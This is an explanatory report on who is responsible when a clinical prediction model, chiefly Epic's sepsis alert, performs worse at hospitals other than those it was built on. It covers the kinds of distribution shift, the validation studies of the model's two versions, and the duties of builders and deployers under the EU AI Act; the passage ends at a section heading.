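# Who answers for distribution shift when one firm builds a model and another deploys it

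## What distribution shift is, and what it means to answer for it

Hospitals buy many of their predictive models from outside firms. A typical example is an alert for sepsis, which is organ failure triggered by an infection. Sepsis is a leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States, and early treatment can save lives. The software estimates each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic record, and warns staff when the estimate passes a set level. The seller fitted the model to records from other hospitals, where patients may have been younger, blood may have been tested on different machines, and doctors may have ordered tests for different reasons. Such differences can make the warnings worse than the seller's own tests suggested.

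Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. A hospital that builds its own model has all the available knowledge and control for dealing with shift, but when it buys one, these are split between the hospital and the developer. It is then often unclear which of them should have prevented a failure, which should have spotted it, and which should pay if a patient is harmed.

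In this report, the builder is the firm that designs and trains a model and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work. European law makes nearly the same distinction. Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, the builder is the "provider", a term that also covers a firm that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. In medical-device law, the term is "manufacturer". A hospital that trains a model for its own wards is both builder and deployer.

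The split between builder and deployer is common in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, sells the best-known sepsis model. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running its second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to company figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

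### Three kinds of shift

X stands for the model's inputs about a patient, and Y for the outcome it predicts, here whether the patient develops sepsis. P(X) is the mix of patients, P(Y) the share who develop sepsis, and P(Y|X) the risk of sepsis for a patient with given inputs. The model estimates P(Y|X). P(X|Y) describes what patients with and without sepsis each look like in the data.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and begins to admit a different population. If the hospital sees more 75-year-olds, but a 75-year-old with a certain pulse and temperature runs the same risk as before, this is purely covariate shift. In theory, a model that has P(Y|X) exactly right would be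 unaffected. But builders work with a finite number of records, and a model tends to fit best where the development data are most plentiful, as Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*. If few of the records came from 75-year-olds, the model's estimates for them are largely extrapolation.

Prevalence shift, also known as label shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, sepsis becomes more or less common, but patients with sepsis look the same as before, and so do patients without it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Prevalence can vary widely. Across the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of hospital encounters.

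Concept shift is a change in the link between inputs and outcome, so the same inputs come to mean something different. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy opacity on a chest X-ray, which doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but which after 2020 might be COVID-19. Concept shift can also happen when people redefine the outcome. Finlayson and colleagues note that competing guidelines for identifying sepsis produce differences between hospitals and over time, and that payment rules favouring a sepsis diagnosis have raised the number of recorded cases.

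These categories are easy to confuse because P(Y|X) changes under both prevalence shift and concept shift. A table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that P(X|Y) stays the same under prevalence shift but changes under concept shift. A rise in the sepsis rate doesn't prove prevalence shift either, since an influx of frail patients would raise the rate even if no individual's risk had changed. Wan, Caffo and Vedula's *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) drops the requirement that everything else stay fixed, because real shifts tend to occur together. Shifts in hospitals do tend to occur together, but the strict definitions are still useful because the remedies differ. Prevalence shift may need only a correction to one number in the model, whereas concept shift requires relearning the relationship between X and Y from local outcomes,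 which the two firms are not equally placed to do.

Some shifts are harmless. If the only inputs that change are ones that barely affect the model's output, patients can look unusual without the predictions getting worse. Finlayson and colleagues use the term "dataset shift" only for mismatches that hurt performance. The broader definition suits a discussion of duties better, because somebody has to examine a mismatch to know whether it is harmless.

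### What shift does to a model's performance

A patient's score triggers an alert when it reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't. Both measures group patients by whether they have sepsis, which nobody at the bedside knows yet. A nurse can judge how seriously to take an alert from the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct.

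Two further measures do not depend on a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk develop sepsis.

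A model can rank patients well and still get their probabilities wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking of patients would be the same, but even a patient at extreme risk would appear safe. In their worked example, a real ovarian cancer model had an AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

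Prevalence shift does its damage in the same quiet way. By Bayes' rule,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

At a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, an alert with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 would catch 56 of the 70 cases among 1,000 patients. It would also go off for 15% of the other 930, which is about 140 false alarms, so its PPV would be 56 out of roughly 196, or 29%. At a hospital where 2% have sepsis, the same alert would catch 16 of 20 cases and raise 147 false alarms among the other 980 patients, for a PPV of 16 out of 163, or about 10%. Staff there would see about nine false alarms for every true one, compared with five for every two at the first hospital. They may well conclude that the product is broken, even though the model and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are unchanged.

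Pure prevalence shift disrupts the model's calibration. It changes every patient's odds of sepsis by the same factor, the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. Here that is (0.02/0.98) / (0.07/0.93), or about 0.27. A patient whom the model correctly put at 30% in the first hospital has a true risk of about 10% in the second, but the model still outputs 30%. Statisticians can correct this by adjusting the model's intercept, the constant that sets its general level of risk, but they need a good estimate of the local sepsis rate, which Wan and colleagues warn is hard to obtain in practice.

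Real hospitals rarely differ in prevalence alone. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the alert caught 60% of cases. PPV was 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, which had the most sepsis, and 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the least. It was lowest, at 13%, at the University of Michigan, where the sepsis rate lay between those two, so prevalence alone cannot explain the order. Specificity also ranged from 0.83 at Michigan to 0.96 at MetroHealth, so the patients, or the way staff tested and recorded them, must have differed too.

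Two firms can also disagree about a model's performance without any distribution shift if they count its predictions differently. An alert system rescores each patient many times a day. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 and 4% when they counted every prediction separately. A hospital has to know which count the builder used before it complains that a model falls short of its advertised figures.

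### Where shift comes from

A model can fail at a new hospital, or at the same hospital a year later. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) treats these as one problem by defining a site as a location in both time and space. But the distinction matters for dividing duties. A difference between hospitals exists on the day the model goes live, so somebody could have tested for it. A change over time comes after the model has passed its tests, so only someone still monitoring the model will find it.

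The COVID-19 pandemic produced the best-known example of distribution shift over time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off Epic's sepsis alert after nurses reported too many warnings. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Finlayson and colleagues read the Michigan episode as a change in what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. But hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker, which would be covariate shift and might leave the alerts as accurate as before. The 24-hospital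 study did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from its counts which explanation is right.

No firm caused the pandemic, but either party can cause other shifts. A hospital's laboratory may adopt a more sensitive assay for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, after which a detectable level no longer means what it meant in the training data. A routine update to the record system may redefine one of the model's inputs. Epic, the builder, replaced its original regression model in 2022 with an ensemble of decision trees. This changed the model rather than the data, but the effect on the ward can be much the same, because a threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one. Even a successful alert can change the data, because staff who get earlier warnings may order cultures and antibiotics earlier, and hospitals commonly use those orders to decide who counts as a sepsis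 case.

Some failures at new sites are not due to shift. Lasko and colleagues separate causes inherent in how hospitals treat, test and record patients from those the model-maker controls. The latter include overfitting, where a model relies on patterns that were in the training data only by chance, and leakage, where the training data contain clues, such as a first dose of antibiotics, that give the answer away. They suspect that inherent causes drive many failures, but know of no experiment that has measured the proportions. This leaves room for dispute, because a builder can blame the hospital's patients for a failure caused by poor fitting, and a hospital without access to the training data will struggle to show otherwise.

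### Three senses of answering for a failure

Responsibility for a failed alert can refer to three duties: to prevent the failure, to notice and correct it, or to compensate whoever it harmed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that helps distinguish them. The first two fall under what Hart called role-responsibility, the tasks and obligations that come with a position. The duty to compensate belongs to legal liability. Both differ from causal responsibility, which requires only that an actor be one cause among several. The builder and the hospital can therefore both have caused the same missed case, but that alone does not settle what either of them owed.

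Suppose a hospital replaces its blood analyser, and the new machine gives slightly lower readings for lactate, a marker of sepsis. The sepsis model's scores fall, and a patient with sepsis goes six hours without an alert and dies. The builder was best able to prevent this, because it could have trained the model on data from several makes of analyser or warned buyers that the model was sensitive to the difference. The hospital was the one able to notice the problem, because it had ordered the machine and its nurses were treating the patients the alert missed. Both have a part in correcting it. The hospital can lower the threshold or turn the alert off within hours, but the builder has to redesign the model. The family might sue the hospital for compensation, and the hospital's contract might contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from a stated cause, that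 makes the builder pay. A different contract could leave the hospital to pay everything. *What's my role?* (2024) observes that, under vicarious liability, the law can even make a party pay for harm it did not contribute to.

Most of the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* wanted the vendor and the healthcare provider to monitor AI together, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". But sharing that duty also carries a risk. *What's my role?* lists three ways role duties fail: nobody assigns them, two parties both hold them, or nobody communicates them. The first is an easy mistake when one firm buys a model from another, because each can assume the other is monitoring it.

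Porter and colleagues add that a party assigned a duty must be able to carry it out with the capabilities and support it has. For a supplied clinical model, whether a firm can do so depends on what it normally sees and controls.

| | Builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Training data, model internals, results from several sites | Local patients and their outcomes, workflow, changes in equipment and record-keeping |
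| Controls | Choice of inputs, fitting of the model, new versions, documentation | Alert threshold, who receives alerts and how they respond, whether the alert runs at all |

The division is not absolute. Epic's second version allows a hospital to adjust the model's parameters using its own past records, and all four health systems in the 2026 validation did so before switching it on. The deployer also doesn't automatically learn what the builder sees. Epic had tested that version at three sites and found AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86, but Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company as the source for those figures.

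## What happened when clinical risk models moved to new hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it. Epic had developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations, which it did not name, and its documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hospital researchers later ran external validations, testing the model on patients from hospitals that had played no part in building it, and mostly got lower figures. The cause of a shortfall matters when dividing responsibility for it. If the new patients are different, the builder can fairly ask why the hospital did not test the model first. But a hospital could not have achieved the advertised figure, however careful it was, if the builder's measurement overstated the model's performance.

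### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known test took place at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. Michigan Medicine triggered an alert at a score of 6 on the model's scale of 0 to 100. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics anyway in 660 of the 843 cases the model caught, so an alert might have made a difference in the other 183.

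Epic rejected the findings. In a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before going live, and had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team but not the doctors and nurses on a ward. Epic added that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in real use it would probably have picked up the 183 whom clinicians might have missed.

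The threshold argument is weak. Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for its own alerts, and Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, note that Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better. Finding each of them took about 38 alerts, which may be acceptable if a nurse can rule out sepsis in a minute, but not if every alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics.

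Michigan is a large referral centre with many complex patients, so its result might not have held elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network, on more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, later obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis (0.54 and 0.56) and highest at the two where fewer than 5% did (0.72 at both). At the other hospitals, the AUROC did not consistently fall as the sepsis rate rose. For example, it was 0.70 at a hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% and 0.60 at one with a rate of 6.5%.

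Prevalence shift alone cannot explain this spread, since it leaves the AUROC unchanged. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several health conditions at once. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, yet large academic centres had bought this one. The study period fell almost entirely within the pandemic, so the figures may not describe an ordinary year.

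### The switch-off in April 2020

Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalls that nurses had come to find the number of alerts untenable. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong, Cao and colleagues studied, the share of patients setting off an alert on a given day kept rising, reaching 23% by the fourth week after a health system's first case and staying there in the fifth. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase, but results varied at smaller ones.

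The model may not have become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues treat the episode as dataset shift, but Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite the large difference in alerts. If so, much of the surge came from sicker patients crossing a fixed threshold. The hospital could still have had good reason to stop an alert that was working as its builder intended. Many hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, which antibiotics treat, and their staff had little time to spare.

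Michigan must have turned the alerts back on after the pause, at some point before November 2024, because Wong, Currey and colleagues record that the hospital was using version 1 for live alerts until it moved to version 2.

### Epic's other models

Epic also sells models for other risks, and these give some idea of whether the sepsis model was an exception. Patel and colleagues found 22 external validations published between January 2018 and August 2025, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They combined the results in a meta-analysis, which gives one weighted average for each model.

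| Epic model | Studies | Pooled AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Epic's own AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) |
| End-of-life care index | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 (no interval given) |

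The sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell below Epic's own range, though the readmission model only just did, as the two intervals meet at 0.73 after rounding. The missed-appointments model did much worse than Epic claimed, but Epic published no interval for comparison. The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on an ordinary ward, roughly matched Epic's figure. So did a model of deaths in intensive care. Its only external study, at the Mayo Clinic, found an AUROC of 0.89, compared with Epic's 0.90.

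The deterioration index may have kept its accuracy better at new hospitals because hospitals record its outcome, death or transfer to intensive care, in much the same way, whereas they disagree about who has sepsis. It also stayed accurate during at least some of the pandemic, with an AUROC of 0.80 at Michigan both for patients with COVID-19 and for those without. But its AUROC was only 0.63 in another study of 500 COVID-19 patients, and it ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, so a buyer could not have predicted its own result from the average.

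The end-of-life index predicts an equally clear outcome, death, but it fell well short of Epic's figure. The choice of patients explains much of the gap. Two of the index's three external studies included only people with cancer, and their AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.73. In the third, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82. Ranking patients by risk of death is harder when nearly all of them are gravely ill than when some are healthy. The readmission model's performance also varied with its patients. Its AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance, among 467 people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. It was 0.69 at a hospital in Lucerne and 0.76 at Duke Raleigh Hospital, where it exceeded the figure Epic had advertised.

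The pooled sepsis figure also needs careful interpretation because it covers only two health systems, both of which found the model poor. Nine of its eleven sites are the hospitals in Lyons's network, and the other two are sets of Michigan patients from overlapping periods. When Wong, Currey and colleagues later ran version 1 of the model in the background at four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in at least one of them it performed as well as Epic had promised.

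Patel and colleagues offer possible reasons for the shortfalls, including overfitting, differences between patient populations and changes over time. They also list differences in alert thresholds, though these cannot affect an AUROC. They advise hospitals to at least run a model silently on their own patients before using it. This puts the work on the deployer, which makes sense when results vary so much between sites, but the builder should still explain how it arrived at its own performance figure.

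### Version 2 and local training

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It was trained on cases that met the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires organ dysfunction around the time staff suspect an infection. Version 1 had fixed weights, so hospitals had tuned it largely by choosing thresholds and deciding who received the alerts, but they could train version 2 locally.

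Wong, Currey and colleagues followed version 2 at four health systems, starting when each went live. Their study covered 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. All four systems used locally trained models, and the researchers applied the same definition of sepsis at each.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
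| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

This result is much better than version 1's. Three of the sites matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests, and Michigan fell just short. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 on the same patients at every site and every threshold, so the improvement cannot be due to easier patients.

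Michigan needed a score threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it might not have noticed for months. A builder can recommend a starting threshold, but a hospital can learn what a score means on its own wards only from its own patients' outcomes.

A higher AUROC did not mean a longer warning. At Emory, the median warning was under two hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, which is more complex and harder to predict. The two sites with the lowest AUROCs were the referral centres, where most cases began after the patient had left the emergency department. The team also points to differences in how quickly hospitals obtain a blood count, which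 the model needs early in a stay.

False alarms remained common. At Michigan the PPV was 13%, against 12% in the 2021 study of version 1. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different definitions of sepsis and different groups of patients, but a nurse there might not have noticed much improvement. If each score is counted separately over a 12-hour prediction window, staff at the four sites would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case.

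Wong, Currey and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from local training, because all four sites had done it. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local training at three hospitals in the Tufts system near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86, which is at the top of Epic's range, so the supplied model can do well at a new site, at least by that measure. Local training may still help. Tuttle's team took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, but from the whole stay for everyone else, and the two studies differ too much to isolate the effect of local training.

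The Tufts study also found that a hospital's settings can make a model much less accurate. Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it goes off, so that staff are interrupted less. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute and counted every prediction, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms had silenced later warnings for patients who were developing sepsis. The builder does not control that setting, and the hospital may not realise that it affects accuracy.

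### The same predictions under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 of the model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the alerts could not have changed their behaviour. The researchers evaluated the same predictions against three common definitions of sepsis. Under the definition behind a federal measure of hospital quality, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.94. Under Sepsis-3, which was used to train the model, the figures were 2.9% and 0.89. Under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, they were 2.0% and 0.85.

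Changing the definition of sepsis moved the result by as much as 0.09. That is almost as much as moving from Michigan to Cleveland, the widest gap among the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, which moved it by 0.10. If a hospital and a supplier have not agreed on a definition, both could report honest figures and each conclude that the other is wrong.

The choice of patients mattered even more. Two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency department visits that ended without admission. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.92 among those visits and 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure of 0.89 combines the two groups, so it overstates how well the model performs for a ward doctor, who sees only admitted patients. The type of hospital made little difference, with AUROCs of 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90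 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two very small hospitals.

### A model that travelled well

Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that updates patients' risk scores every hour. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a test of the model by Valan and colleagues (2025) on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, so a sepsis model can move from an academic hospital to a community one and still rank patients very well at every site.

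The setting probably helped, because emergency departments see many people who are plainly not septic, and most of the sepsis they treat began before the patient arrived. Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's version 2 also reached 0.90 in a study of emergency visits alone. The evaluation was not fully independent, since one of Valan's co-authors, Ratliff, had helped introduce Sepsis Watch at Duke. The result is good evidence that poor transfer is avoidable, but weaker evidence that Sepsis Watch would have done better than Epic's model on the wards at Michigan.

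### How much of the gap was distribution shift

These teams' results narrow the possible explanations for a model's shortfall, but none of the teams measured exactly how much each cause contributed. Doing so takes formal methods and usually some of the builder's data.

Much of the gap for version 1 at Michigan probably came from how sepsis was measured. Singh, who also co-authored the 2021 study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted patients as septic if their hospital billed for sepsis, although billing habits vary between departments and hospitals. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Singh said, without accusing Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

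Kamran and colleagues showed how much timing matters by evaluating version 1 in three ways on 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 and the model caught 79% of cases when they used every prediction up to discharge. Those figures fell to 0.62 and 38% when they kept only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 and 20% when they kept only those from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. Distribution shift played no part, because the hospital and the model were the same throughout, yet the results ranged from above Epic's advertised range to slightly below chance. Timing could therefore account for the whole gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's, but proving that it did would require repeating Epic's original test under Michigan's rules.

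The model's design made timing more important because version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on Kamran's team, suggests that some of the model's data encode that suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the model could look accurate by following the clinicians.

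Part of the drop occurs because early prediction is harder, as the record contains less information. To account for this, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about what doctors had ordered. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cut-off back to the first sign of suspicion. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference between the two drops roughly indicates how much version 1 relied on clinicians' decisions.

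These results also weaken Epic's defence that the model was meant for patients who are hard to recognise. A model with that purpose should be judged on its predictions before anyone suspects sepsis, and those were no better than chance. This test is imperfect because clinicians were about to recognise most of these patients anyway, but it fits the purpose better than an AUROC that includes predictions made after treatment has begun.

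Reliance on doctors' orders can also make distribution shift worse. If doctors at a new hospital order antibiotics earlier, or for different reasons, an order no longer indicates what it did in the training data. The builder's design choice and the hospital's different practice can therefore jointly cause a failure, and it would be artificial to assign it wholly to either. Version 2 seems less exposed to this problem. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no loss of AUROC when they excluded predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded all predictions after the first order for a lactate test.

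The clearest evidence of real shift comes from comparisons within a single study. A generous definition of sepsis can inflate a builder's figure, but it cannot easily explain why results varied across nine hospitals that one team measured, or across the four health systems that used version 2. In both studies, the leading explanation is differences in the patients, including how ill they are and how many develop sepsis after admission. Local habits of testing and recording may also contribute.

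A lower AUROC does not prove that the model's risk estimates are wrong. Suppose a model estimates every patient's risk correctly, and a hospital closes its emergency department, leaving only patients with a risk between 10% and 20%. The estimates would still be right, but the AUROC would fall because the patients' risks would be more alike. A hospital that wants to show that a product is faulty therefore needs to check calibration too, but most of the studies Patel and colleagues collected did not report it.

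The builder and the hospital could each see one part of the problem. Epic had chosen the billing labels, the timing and the inputs, and could have explained their consequences before selling the model. Only the hospitals could see how many of their own patients developed sepsis on the wards. Hospital researchers did much of the work of combining this information. The Michigan study appeared three years after the release of version 1, and the first large multicentre study of version 2 more than three years after that version's release.

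### Accuracy and harm to patients

These studies measured accuracy and do not show that anyone came to harm because a model performed worse at a new hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues say they did not design their study to examine deaths or other outcomes. The 67% of cases that version 1 missed at Michigan include patients whom doctors recognised without an alert. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw staff away from other patients, which is plausible, but they did not measure either effect. They do cite a study in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when version 1 was used, which shows a lack of benefit but not injury.

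The worst cases may also be mislabelled in the data. As Wong, Currey and colleagues applied Sepsis-3, a patient counted as septic only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If a patient's sepsis triggered no alert and staff neither recognised nor treated it, the study would have recorded that patient as not having sepsis.

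## What instructions for use can and cannot settle

The instructions for use are the document that sets out a model's purpose, tested performance, limits and required handling. A builder would normally explain choices such as Epic's billing labels and its use of antibiotic orders there. Clear instructions would have helped Michigan Medicine judge how much to rely on Epic's AUROC, but not how the model would perform on the hospital's own wards.

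European law links the two firms' duties through the instructions for use, though the relevant rules do not apply yet. The United States requires a similar disclosure for predictive models in certified hospital software, but only until 28 December 2026.

### What the AI Act asks of each side

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include products that an outside body must assess before sale, such as many medical devices, and systems put to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the articles on instructions and on deployers' duties did not change.

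The builder's duties on data depend on the intended purpose, which is the use and conditions of use that the builder specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 10 requires the builder's training and test data to be sufficiently representative for that purpose, and Article 10(4) requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A builder that offers a sepsis model for every adult inpatient in Europe therefore needs more varied data than one that offers it only for emergency departments in large hospitals. A builder presumably does not need data from each customer, since a setting can be a type of hospital. The duty extends only as far as the intended purpose requires, and the builder decides how to word that purpose.

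Article 13 requires the builder to state in the instructions the accuracy it measured, the accuracy a deployer can expect, the metrics behind both, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable risks to health, the human oversight the system needs, any changes the builder has already planned, and how often the system needs maintenance. The builder has to give performance for particular groups of people, and details of the input and training data, only "when appropriate", though both matter a great deal for distribution shift. A builder might use those words to justify leaving out that its sepsis labels came from bills. A hospital could reply that the same article requires complete and correct instructions, and that nobody can interpret an AUROC without knowing what counted as a case.

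Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life, and the builder must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no figure for "appropriate" and leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks. The consistency requirement could matter more, because if a model's accuracy falls after a hospital changes its blood analyser, the hospital can argue that the model no longer performs consistently. The builder can reply that, under the same article's robustness requirement, a system need only be "as resilient as possible" to inconsistencies in its surroundings. Courts and regulators have yet to choose between these readings.

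Article 26 requires the hospital to take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. To the extent that the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This duty is awkward for a hospital because it cannot choose its patients to resemble those in the builder's data. It can still choose its laboratory equipment, check that each field in its records feeds the right input, and keep the model off wards outside the intended purpose. A hospital that buys a new lactate analyser controls that input, but it can protect the model from the change only if somebody has told it that the model is sensitive to the make of analyser. The builder is more likely to know this.

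Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the builder. If the hospital has reason to think that following the instructions could endanger patients' health, it must alert the builder or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, such as a death to which the system contributed even indirectly, the hospital must tell the builder first and immediately. Article 72 requires the builder to have a written plan for post-market monitoring, in which it collects and reviews experience from use to identify when the AI system needs correcting.

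Under these articles, the builder describes how to monitor the model, and the hospital monitors it and reports its findings to the builder. The first step is the weak point, because if the builder only instructs staff to watch for unexpected results, the hospital can meet its monitoring duty without ever calculating sensitivity or PPV. Article 26 also does not expressly require a hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it in care.

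### When a hospital becomes the builder

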